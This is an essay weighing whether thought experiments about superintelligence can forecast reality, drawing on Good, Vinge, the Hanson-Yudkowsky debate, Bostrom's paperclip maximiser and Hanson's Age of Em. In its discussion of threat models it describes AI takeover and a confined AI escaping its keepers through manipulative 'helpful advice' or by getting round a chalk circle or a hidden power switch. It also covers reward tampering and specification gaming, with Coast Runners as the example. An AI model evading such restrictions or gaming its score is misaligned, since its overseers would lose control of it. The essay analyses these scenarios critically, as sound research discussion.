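# Do thought experiments about superintelligence help forecast the real world, or are they science fiction?

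## What is the dispute about?

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but since the 1960s mathematicians, economists, philosophers and novelists have argued about what would happen if somebody did. A typical argument starts with a laboratory building such a machine. Designing AI is a cognitive task, so the machine can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Soon the laboratory has machines that out-think every human engineer, general and politician. Within a few years, those machines have either cured most diseases and made the world many times richer, or taken over the world and killed everyone.

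Some readers see a thought experiment about superintelligence as a sober warning, and others see it as science fiction. They are often judging different claims, because a writer can mean different things by the same few sentences.

Every thought experiment about superintelligence starts from a capability premise, the assumption that AI of a stated ability exists. A cautious writer adds only an inference, for example that a machine better than every human AI researcher could improve its own design. This is a conditional claim, about what would follow if the premise were true, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can accept it without contradiction.

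The laboratory story can also work as a thought experiment, an imagined case that tests a claim or draws out its consequences. For example, imagining a machine that is brilliant but indifferent challenges the belief that any very intelligent machine would be kind, even if such a machine is unlikely. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is paperclips, is one such machine. With details such as the laboratory's address, budget and rivals, and a government that reacts, the story becomes a scenario, which describes one possible course of events in order and gives reasons for each step. AI 2027, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, is an example. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date that can be checked against events.

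To turn the conditional claim into a forecast, writers need to multiply its probability by the chance that the condition holds, but they often skip this step. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2040, and takeover a 20% chance if it does exist, should put the chance of takeover by that route at 10%. Mocking the date doesn't rebut the 20% estimate, and a writer who has defended that estimate still has to justify the date.

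### Three complaints in one phrase

"Science fiction", as a criticism, runs together three faults, and a text can have any one of them without the others.

Some critics object that writers assume superintelligence without arguing that it is plausible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many such objections in order to rebut them. The sceptics it covers see no clear path from present tools to general intelligence. In 2015 one of them, the computer scientist Michael Littman, compared work on the safety of such systems to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars, and called the whole context "absurdly speculative". The gap between existing AI and general intelligence has shrunk a great deal since then. An economist writing on Econlib was blunter, expressing surprise that anyone accepted superintelligence as plausible at all and arguing that although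 we can imagine a mind that keeps making itself smarter, observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does.

Other critics accept the premise of a superintelligent machine but object that the steps from great intelligence to a transformed world are missing. One sceptic in the same survey described the path to catastrophe as a chain of ifs, any one of which could fail and prevent it. This argument has some force, because ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have about a 35% chance of all happening. It is weaker if the steps depend on one another or if several paths lead to the same outcome. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as AI becomes more sophisticated. That may well be true, but it doesn't supply any of the missing steps.

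In *When Machines Improve Machines* and a companion essay, Vinding points out that "intelligence" sometimes means cognitive ability and sometimes the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. A writer who establishes that a machine has cognitive ability, and then reasons as if it could achieve goals in general, has left out most of the steps between the two.

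The remaining complaint is that vivid stories take the place of evidence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made it in a 2011 debate whose transcript appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson said that the lone genius in a basement whose invention conquers the world is popular in fiction because it is "such an attractive fantasy". Real innovation, he said, mostly comes in small pieces from many sources.

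Defenders reply that assuming a capability to see what follows from it is an ordinary modelling choice. They add that a concrete story exposes errors that abstract argument hides, because its author has to say who does what, and when. There is no general defence for missing steps, so an author has to supply them. People have long disagreed about how much support a step needs, and from which field.

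### Good and Vinge

The modern form of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, would then "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

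Good states both the premise and the conditional claim in a few lines, but the first does not imply the second. A machine that could design a better machine would not necessarily lead to further improvements of the same size. If each redesign adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first step, and there is no intelligence explosion. Good also forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure does not refute the conditional claim, which is a strength or a weakness depending on what one wanted from the argument. Good's practical conclusion, quoted by the online library organism.earth, was that human survival depends on building the machine early, which would surprise many of the writers who later used his argument as a warning.

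The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the singularity, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay mixes the kinds of claim set out above. Besides the forecast, it contains a thought experiment about confinement, in which masters who think a million times more slowly than you keep you shut in your house. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. But Vinge had doubts about whether speed could substitute for quality of thought, and asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human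 insight.

Vinge also named a sign that would count against his prediction. If nobody could automate chip design as it grew more complex, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start. He was much less definite about the aftermath. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall" across the future. He could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two later. Yet the essay has confident passages on what such minds might do to people, even though stories set after the singularity have no basis if our models really do fail there.

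### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The demand that such stories rest on economics developed during an argument between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They already disagreed in 2005 about the outside view, which means predicting a case from how similar past cases turned out instead of from its own details. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough. Hanson proposed gathering the occasions on which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then counting how often the event came and how long it took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen this class of cases with a good idea of what the count would show, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N.

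Three years later they resumed the debate at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should escape the same limit.

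Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson used growth economics to read history as a series of growth modes, beginning with animal brains about 600 million years ago, then humans (2 million years ago), farming (10,000) and industry (200). He thought the next mode might double the world economy every week to month. His concepts gave reason to doubt that one project would leave everybody else behind, but they were compatible with explosive growth.

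Yudkowsky divided prediction problems by what one can know about them. Physics allows an exact calculation for a moon rocket, even if nobody has seen one before. For familiar kinds of project, past results predict better than detailed plans, because planners are always too optimistic. Other problems are so new that past cases also mislead, because the causes have changed. The best one can do then is to picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend by thinking at human speed. If well-designed minds that run a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much.

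Yudkowsky offered a mathematical argument. If a constant force improves something, its level *y* grows linearly, *y = mt*. If the thing improves itself, its growth rate depends on its current level, *dy/dt = my*, and it grows exponentially, *y = e^(mt)*. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same, so he argued that using the gains to improve the brains themselves should make growth either faster than exponential or peter out. Steady growth between those extremes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson replied that models of explosive growth are easy to find. He compared the argument to a start-up that surveys many models of demand, finds that some predict slow growth and others explosive growth, and asks for money on the basis of the explosive ones. In real economies, he argued, dozens of factors speed one another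 up, and the combined result has usually been ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps.

Hanson argued that anyone can invent a new concept, so people should show that it works on nearby cases, where data are plentiful, before trusting it on distant ones. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth against events, but Yudkowsky's main idea, "optimization", had no such record.

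Yudkowsky's replies were good. He asked which concepts, tested only on the world before humans, would have predicted humans, and Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough information. Yudkowsky also pointed out that past data can fit several concepts equally well. Moore's Law might describe progress per year, per dollar of investment, or per unit of thinking by researchers, and these versions give different predictions once the researchers are themselves running on the chips. He then questioned Hanson's own growth model, in which machine workers become cheaper and more plentiful but never faster than people. Hanson defended this as standard practice, since economists combine the number of workers and their speed into one quantity of labour. He also called the model early and crude, and accepted that research labour might respond to speed differently. I think tested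 theory could not settle this point, because history contains no case of researchers starting to think a hundred times faster.

By the end of their exchange, Hanson thought little of Yudkowsky's core argument was left. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that one machine would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, far more than AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work up to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument as well as a one-week takeoff. When they debated on stage in 2011, the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 at the start and Hanson 33 to 32 at the end, with many more people undecided than before.

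Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson won the argument about past cases. One commenter classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with growth transitions and concluded that another was perhaps overdue. Both were taking the outside view, but they chose different past cases for comparison. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. By 2013 Hanson claimed only that past transitions give a "useful, if weak" starting estimate. That is a good reason to be less confident in a sudden local takeoff, but a poor reason to rule one out.

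Hanson kept asking for tested abstractions, and in *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he named untested ones as his main criticism of AI risk discussions. Other critics want every step of a story about superintelligence to be grounded in evidence about costs, resources, incentives or institutions. Vinding argues that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can, because even a million times as many programmers, human or artificial, would soon be waiting for chips and electricity.

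## What can an imagined superintelligence establish about the actual world?

Physicists have learned about the world from imagined cases for centuries, and Galileo's falling stones are the standard example. This is puzzling because an imagined case contains no new observations.

Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reprints the dialogue in which Galileo answered him. Galileo imagines a large stone that falls at a speed of eight tied to a small stone that falls at four. The small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at more than eight. It cannot do both, so the rule is false. Galileo's spokesman concludes that large and small bodies fall at the same speed, provided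 they are equally dense.

The refutation is more secure than this conclusion. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, points out that the argument would not work if the speed of a fall depended on colour, because tying two red balls together doesn't make a redder ball and so produces no contradiction. Galileo's reasoning rules out theories in which speed depends on weight, or on anything else that adds up when you join two objects. Other theories have to be tested by observation. One of Galileo's characters says he has made the test, and that a cannonball of a hundred pounds or more landed less than a span ahead of a half-pound musket ball after a fall of 200 cubits.

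### Where the knowledge comes from

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in disguise. Pure thought can only transform what we already know, so the conclusion deserves exactly as much trust as the premises and the reasoning. Norton supports this by rewriting famous thought experiments as arguments with numbered premises. In one, Einstein imagined laying measuring rods on a spinning disc. Under special relativity, a rod contracts when it moves along its length but not when it moves sideways. More rods therefore fit around the rim than the usual formula for circumference predicts, so the disc's geometry is not Euclidean. Everything we learn about the world from this case was already in the premises, mostly those from special relativity.

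Norton also collects pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite results. If a helicopter rotor doubles in radius and turns half as fast, it pushes down twice as much air each second at half the speed, so its lift stays the same. Repeating this forever gives an infinitely large rotor that provides lift without turning. But an ordinary rotor that doesn't turn provides no lift, and doubling its size never changes that, so an infinitely large one should provide none either. Norton says that at least one argument in such a pair has a false premise or a bad step, and that the remedy is to find it. Here the fault is probably the step to infinity, because two ways of reaching the same imaginary rotor give different answers. Writers who reason about a machine of unlimited intelligence take a similar step.

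Brown disagrees with Norton about a small number of cases, including Galileo's. People moved from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's without new data, and the new theory is not a truth of logic, since objects could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Brown concludes that we sometimes perceive laws of nature directly, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive mathematical truths, though the perception can be wrong. Even if Brown is right, this helps little with superintelligence, because two people who "see" opposite futures would have no way to settle their disagreement. With Norton's method, they could at least compare premises.

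The historian of science Thomas Kuhn believed that thought experiments expose faults in our concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), he held that they can reveal a conflict between nature and our expectations, and suggest how to revise both the expectations and the theory behind them. This requires no new data, because the fault was in how people described the data they already had.

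On most of these accounts, thought experiments still draw on experience, often without anyone noticing. One of the physicist Ernst Mach's favourite examples was a chain draped over two frictionless slopes. It is hard to say whether the chain will slide until you imagine adding links underneath to close the loop. If the closed loop slid, it would slide for ever, and we know from long experience that nothing does. Readers can judge this case because they have handled objects all their lives. They have no comparable experience of minds far abler than their own, so their intuitions about what a superintelligence would "obviously" do are much less trustworthy.

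The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes wanted her colleagues "to use science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy". She objected to puzzles about personal identity, such as people who split in two like amoebas, because they leave out the background we would need to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that we should add the missing detail, and that we can learn a lot by asking whether stars would form if gravity obeyed a different law. That reply works well for gravity because a physicist can change one equation, keep the others and calculate, but nobody has equations for a society that contains a superintelligence.

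### Invented economies

Economists also lack laws as exact as those of physics, yet they routinely draw conclusions about real economies from invented ones. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines what justifies this.

One of Sugden's examples is George Akerlof's imaginary market for used cars, in which only the seller knows how good a car is. Quality varies evenly from zero upwards, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay *p*, and no cars are sold at any price. In another example, Thomas Schelling scattered two kinds of coin over a grid of 64 squares and moved any coin if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours were of its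 own kind. The coins ended up in sharply separated blocks, even though a coin could stay where most of its neighbours were of the other kind. Sugden repeated this on a computer and got the same result.

Neither model describes a real place. Sugden argues that the step from model to world is always inductive, like expecting Cleveland's housing to be segregated because Baltimore's and Detroit's are. Getting the same result after changing details, such as using hexagons instead of squares, can strengthen the inference, but it only shows that the result holds in other models. The invented world must also be credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about causes. Sugden compares it to a realistic novel, whose readers accept invented events but object if someone acts out of character. An economist makes the same mistake by having people act perfectly rationally in one part of a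 model and follow crude habits in another for no good reason.

This standard is useful for judging stories about superintelligence, though they have less evidence behind them. Schelling could point to segregated cities and to people with mild preferences about their neighbours, and his model linked the two. With superintelligence, nobody has yet observed either the cause or the result. Akerlof's paper also illustrates that a mechanism can be real and still fail to produce its result because something else offsets it. People do sell used cars, and Akerlof described guarantees and brand names as institutions that counteract the problem.

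### The paperclip maximiser as an argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip maximiser famous. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, summarises it in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015. The draft of that review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), describes a machine that has no malice but turns the whole galaxy into paperclips because somebody told it to make them. If its instructions are to make exactly one million, it does so and then uses up the universe's resources checking its count. A machine that is only trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, seizes the same resources to build more computers.

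In Norton's manner, the story becomes a list:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find effective means to a goal.
2. A machine can combine any amount of this ability with almost any goal, including the goal of making paperclips.
3. Matter, energy and continued operation help with almost any goal.
4. People consist of matter and depend on more of it, and they would probably try to stop the machine from taking it.
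5. The machine is able enough to overcome them.
6. Neither its goal nor any restriction on it protects people.
7. So high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals (from 1 and 2).
8. So if anyone built such a machine, it would destroy humanity (from 3 to 6).

The story best supports line 7. Philosophers call this kind of case a "necessity refuter" because it refutes a claim that something must be so by describing a possible exception. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be humane. The story also does what Kuhn described, by separating two ideas that the word "wise" combines, being good at reaching goals and having good goals.

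A critic can still reject premise 2, for instance by holding that any mind that reasons well enough will come to care about others. The best answer is to describe a possible design for the machine, in which one part predicts the results of each available action and another ranks those results by the number of paperclips. Improving the predictions doesn't change the standard used to rank them. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, likewise wrote that it would be up to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations. Real developers may build something quite different, but line 7 requires only one possible design.

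A coherent story about a superintelligence that destroys us shows only that this outcome is possible. An equally able machine whose only goal is that people should flourish is just as coherent, which refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have to destroy us. Estimating the odds between the two outcomes would require knowing how developers choose and train their systems, what mistakes they make and how often they catch them. Davis wrote that Bostrom gave no date and committed himself to no probability, although the tone of his book suggested at least one half.

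### The premise about power

Most of the dispute over line 8 concerns premise 5, that the machine could overcome everybody else. Davis thought Bostrom had assumed this by treating intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit and bring power with it. Davis argued that running a machine ten times faster only saves time, since a slower one could do the same work given ten times as long. Bostrom compared a superintelligence among people to a human among mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant among mice, which has a far larger brain but doesn't control them.

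Bostrom's case for a rapid rise in ability used a simple equation, in which the growth of intelligence *I* equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improvement. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restated the whole argument as numbered propositions and then examined this one. If the machine contributes to its own improvement and the difficulty stays at a constant *k*, then

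*dI/dt = (aI + b)/k*

where *a* and *b* are positive constants for the machine's own contribution and everyone else's. Intelligence then grows exponentially. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, say as *cI + d*, growth settles towards a steady rate of *a/c* and there is no explosion. Benthall gave reasons to expect rising difficulty in the case of prediction. A machine can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the world outside. These are real limits, but Benthall did not show how far above human ability they lie. A machine could stop well short of an explosion and still be much better at prediction than any person.

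*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a February 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than the book makes. Bostrom had called the equations "intended for illustration only" and said that the difficulty would rise near physical limits, if not sooner. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage also complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common. By contrast, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on an effective altruism forum, welcomed the review as the intelligent criticism that the subject needed.

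MIRI had the stronger argument about speed. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, which could easily decide a contest. But MIRI also concedes in its reply that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, building it may delay the machine more than thinking does. On the elephant, MIRI answered that the possible gaps in speed and memory are far larger than any gap between animals, so examples from nature give us no special reason to expect an elephant. That is fair, but they give us no special reason to expect a human among mice either. The two analogies are one of Norton's pairs, and premise 5 needs other support.

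### The premise about safeguards

Davis also disputed premise 6. He thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine would have to solve it to manipulate people, because someone who seems completely amoral is bad at manipulation. He suggested that developers could then name a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine couldn't influence their opinions, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Developers could also hide a device in the machine to cut its power when they send a signal.

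MIRI replied that a machine could understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. This restates premise 2, and it is correct as a claim about what is possible. Chatbots now describe ordinary moral opinion fluently, which supports Davis's point about understanding but doesn't show that a more capable system would act on what it understands. MIRI added that developers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, whereas people disagree about what counts as progress in ethics.

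In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Part of the question is whether a restriction would hold against a very able machine. They took no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but tried to make the question precise by asking what a formal model would have to contain before it could test the usual argument for it.

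In their illustration, Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved. A model can't test his argument unless it includes the Moon's motion, however precise it is otherwise, and even a crude model that includes it might be enough.

One proposal lists conditions that a model must meet to be informative about whether a superintelligence would cause human extinction. Its builders must at least have tried to make it accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of medieval war. Human concerns can't be basic parts of the model, because an agent with one button for "help" and another for "harm" never has to work out what counts as harm. The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, and human extinction must be a possible outcome.

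The model must also give the agent at least one way around its restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a dangerous robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could talk a person into acting for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or find a trick its makers never thought of. Davis's hidden switch is a much better restriction than a chalk circle, but it is also an object in the world that something might reach.

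A proof also requires experts to work out the agent's best strategy, or nearly the best, and prove that they have found it. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world, and each of the five conditions makes a model more realistic and harder to solve. Experiments are an alternative, but the decisive ones might require building the machines that could be dangerous. So if the danger is real, theory and experiment may both be unable to confirm it.

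Kovarik and colleagues raise the possibility that every adequate model is unsolvable, but they do not prove it, and they suggest splitting the problem into parts that researchers can study separately. Their hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never exist. Still, their conditions explain why a story about superintelligence can seem richer than a formal model. A writer can include factories, governments and a cunning machine in a few pages because the writer decides what the machine does without having to calculate it.

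Their conditions also reveal a premise missing from the list above. Thought experiments about goal-driven machines usually treat the goal as if it existed outside the physical world, where nothing could alter it. A real machine would store its goal or its score somewhere, and it might find that changing the score is easier than making paperclips. The machine might then never fill the galaxy with paperclips, though it could still be dangerous if it sought resources to protect itself.

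### Fiction as a source of hypotheses

A story can also be useful before anyone has good evidence for its premises. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) defends speculative fiction using the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people arrive at a hypothesis and how they support it. Bakshi uses fiction to suggest properties that any general intelligence might need. Bakshi then tests these suggestions against research on AI systems, anthropology, law and economics, and keeps only those that at least two independent traditions support. The stories do not support the paper's main thesis, which is a separate claim that the constraints on general intelligence belong to distinct levels of description, such as computation and law, and that none of them reduces to the others.

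Bakshi also points to stories that anticipated later research, such as Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", which Bakshi reads as an early form of the question of how symbols get their meaning. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Bakshi chose the successes in hindsight and did not count the stories that anticipated nothing. But the rule is sound, because coming from a novel does not make a hypothesis worse.

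The paperclip story has been useful because it suggests that a machine may follow the letter of its instructions but defeat their purpose, and researchers can look for that fault in systems that are not dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues mention an AI that went round in circles collecting points in the boat-racing game Coast Runners instead of finishing the race. This is evidence that the fault occurs in real systems, but we can infer very little from it about whether a much more capable system would have the same fault, or the power to do great harm with it.

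### Possibility, mechanism, likelihood, date

Imagination best supports claims about what is possible. One coherent case is enough to refute a claim that something must be true or cannot be true, though people can be wrong about what is coherent. Lucretius, for example, argued that space must be infinite because anyone who reached its edge could throw a spear, which would either fly on or hit something beyond. The argument seemed conclusive until mathematicians described finite spaces with no edge.

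Careful reasoning can also identify a mechanism by which one thing would lead to another, as Akerlof did with hidden information and Bostrom with the usefulness of resources. But we need evidence to know whether the mechanism operates in the real world and whether anything offsets it.

Imagining a superintelligence does very little to establish how likely a hostile one is. Someone who gave it no chance, because they believed great intelligence must be humane, should give it some chance after considering a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. But the story doesn't determine whether that chance should be one in a million or one in two, and its vividness may raise the estimate without good reason.

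Imagination alone supplies no dates. The paperclip story reads the same whether one sets it in 2030 or in 2300.

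## Is it legitimate to assume the capability and work out what follows?

Physicists teach mechanics with frictionless planes, though nobody has ever built one. Bank regulators imagine a deep recession in which unemployment soars and house prices collapse, and calculate which banks would run out of money. They don't have to believe such a recession is coming. If they waited until they knew how likely it was, they might find the weak banks too late.

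A conditional claim can be true however unlikely its premise is. "If the dam breaks, the village will flood" can be true of a sound dam. One engineer can establish it from the volume of the reservoir and the shape of the valley while another inspects the concrete. People who disagree about the dam's condition can still accept that a break would flood the village, and plan for it in advance. Writers who assume a superintelligence and work out the consequences can say that they are doing the same thing.

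The comparison with physics is weaker, because a frictionless plane leaves out only one small force, while a superintelligence would be an enormous addition to the world. A physicist can also polish a real plane and watch the results approach the prediction, but we can check predictions about superintelligence only against much weaker AI. The comparison with regulators is closer, but regulators have records of earlier recessions. These differences make a conditional claim about superintelligence harder to get right, but they aren't a reason to avoid making one.

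### What the arithmetic requires

Let *C* mean that somebody builds AI with the stated capability, and *D* that a disaster such as human extinction happens. Then

*P(D) = P(C) × P(D|C) + P(not C) × P(D|not C)*

where *P(D|C)* is the chance of disaster if the capability exists. Someone who gives the capability a 50% chance, and disaster a 10% chance if it exists, gets 5% from the first product. The other product covers disasters that happen without the capability. It can't be negative, so this person must put the total chance of disaster at 5% or more.

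To change the result, a critic who calls the scenario science fiction has to lower one of the two probabilities by a lot. Bringing the first product down from 5% to 0.1% means cutting either the chance of the capability from 50% to 1% or the chance of disaster, given the capability, from 10% to 0.2%. Being that confident about a technology nobody has seen requires a strong argument.

Some critics dispute the 50%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that no AI had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people in control. AI now does more of AI research, but *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) still cautions that gains over a few generations of self-improvement don't necessarily imply sustained acceleration. Other critics, like Davis, lower the 10%, because they accept superintelligence but doubt that it would have the power or the motive to do great harm. Others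 dispute neither number and object only when a writer fails to multiply them.

### An economy of copied minds

Few people have followed one assumption as far as Hanson did in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain, with the same connections and therefore the same memories and habits. Hanson assumes that within a century or so companies will be able to make ems cheaply, copy them, and run them faster or slower than a person. He also assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks, and that other kinds of AI will still be less than halfway to human ability by then. He works out what follows using "standard consensus science", especially economics, and usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation.

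The argument about wages shows the method at its best. Suppose a company that needs a thousand programmers scans the brain of one excellent programmer and runs a thousand copies. If the copies earn more than it costs to rent their computers, somebody can profit by running another copy and charging slightly less for her work. People keep adding copies until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. Thomas Malthus argued similarly in 1798 that wages fall towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

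The research group Epoch AI has used a standard formula to make a similar argument about AI workers in general. If output is *AL^aK^b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is technology, the wage is the output that one more worker adds, *aAL^(a−1)K^b*. If *a* is one half and capital and technology stay the same, a hundred times as many workers would each earn a tenth as much. More capital or better technology would push wages back up.

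Other results come from physics. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person also reacts a thousand times faster, in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems can talk normally only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson concludes that most ems will crowd into a few dense cities. His estimate that the economy would double about every month has much weaker support. He bases it on the time factories now need to produce machines equal to their own, and on the pattern of earlier jumps in growth.

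The neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg quotes Hanson's probability estimates in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson gave his exact scenario far less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. If the book is useful only when those assumptions hold, these figures suggest he gave them about a one-in-three chance.

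Several reviewers thought that was too high. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), argued that engineers built cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes without copying birds, so they would probably build AI before they copied a brain. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years. They said 5–10% of the way to human ability, and he concluded that the rest would take centuries. Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within fifty years, but had relied on a few enthusiasts for the date of brain emulation. Ten years later, AI has come much further than Hanson's estimate implied, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

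In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he claimed more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems (brain emulations) were the next great change than on how likely that was. This is a reasonable division of labour, but readers who want a forecast also need an estimate of that likelihood from another source.

Parts of the book would still be useful if its premise were false. Sandberg thought Hanson had done too little to make ems plausible, but noted that the economic argument works for any worker that its owner can copy, including ordinary AI. The claims about cities require only very fast minds that have to talk to one another, but the passages on love, religion and tiredness depend on the workers having human minds.

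The economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but disputed what Hanson inferred from it. On Econlib he had praised the book as "hard social science fiction", which keeps to the known laws of physics and social science. But in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules or a shortage of one natural resource could prevent it, as could any essential task that ems did badly, because people would have to do it at their usual speed. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate.

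Caplan also disputed Hanson's hope that ems would leave human property alone, as workers now leave retirees' property alone. Ems would live through thousands of years, or about a hundred generations, in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over that year would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40%. Yet Caplan didn't expect a seizure, because he thought employers would copy the humblest and most docile workers. He could derive either a violent seizure or a peaceful future from Hanson's premise, depending on whose brains the companies scanned.

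Some objections concern the economics itself. Hanson collected reviews in *Age of Em Criticism*, where the economist Peter St Onge doubts that the value of human-like labour could fall as low as the cost of running an em, and the education reformer Neerav Kingsland suggests that copying yourself might become taboo. Hanson replies that before industrialisation, an additional worker usually added very little output despite taboos against having children. The physicist Richard Jones doubts that social science would apply to such a society at all. Hanson answers that economists already apply their theories to distant societies with different technology, which is true, but none of those societies had workers who could be copied quickly.

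Hanson expects efficient institutions because he assumes competition. Alexander noticed another weakness in that assumption. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins used similar reasoning to predict, wrongly, that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

Hanson was less willing to grant other people's premises. He wrote that a sudden local intelligence explosion looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander found this odd coming from someone who had just described millimetre-tall robots that think a thousand times faster than we do.

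### How hard is the technology?

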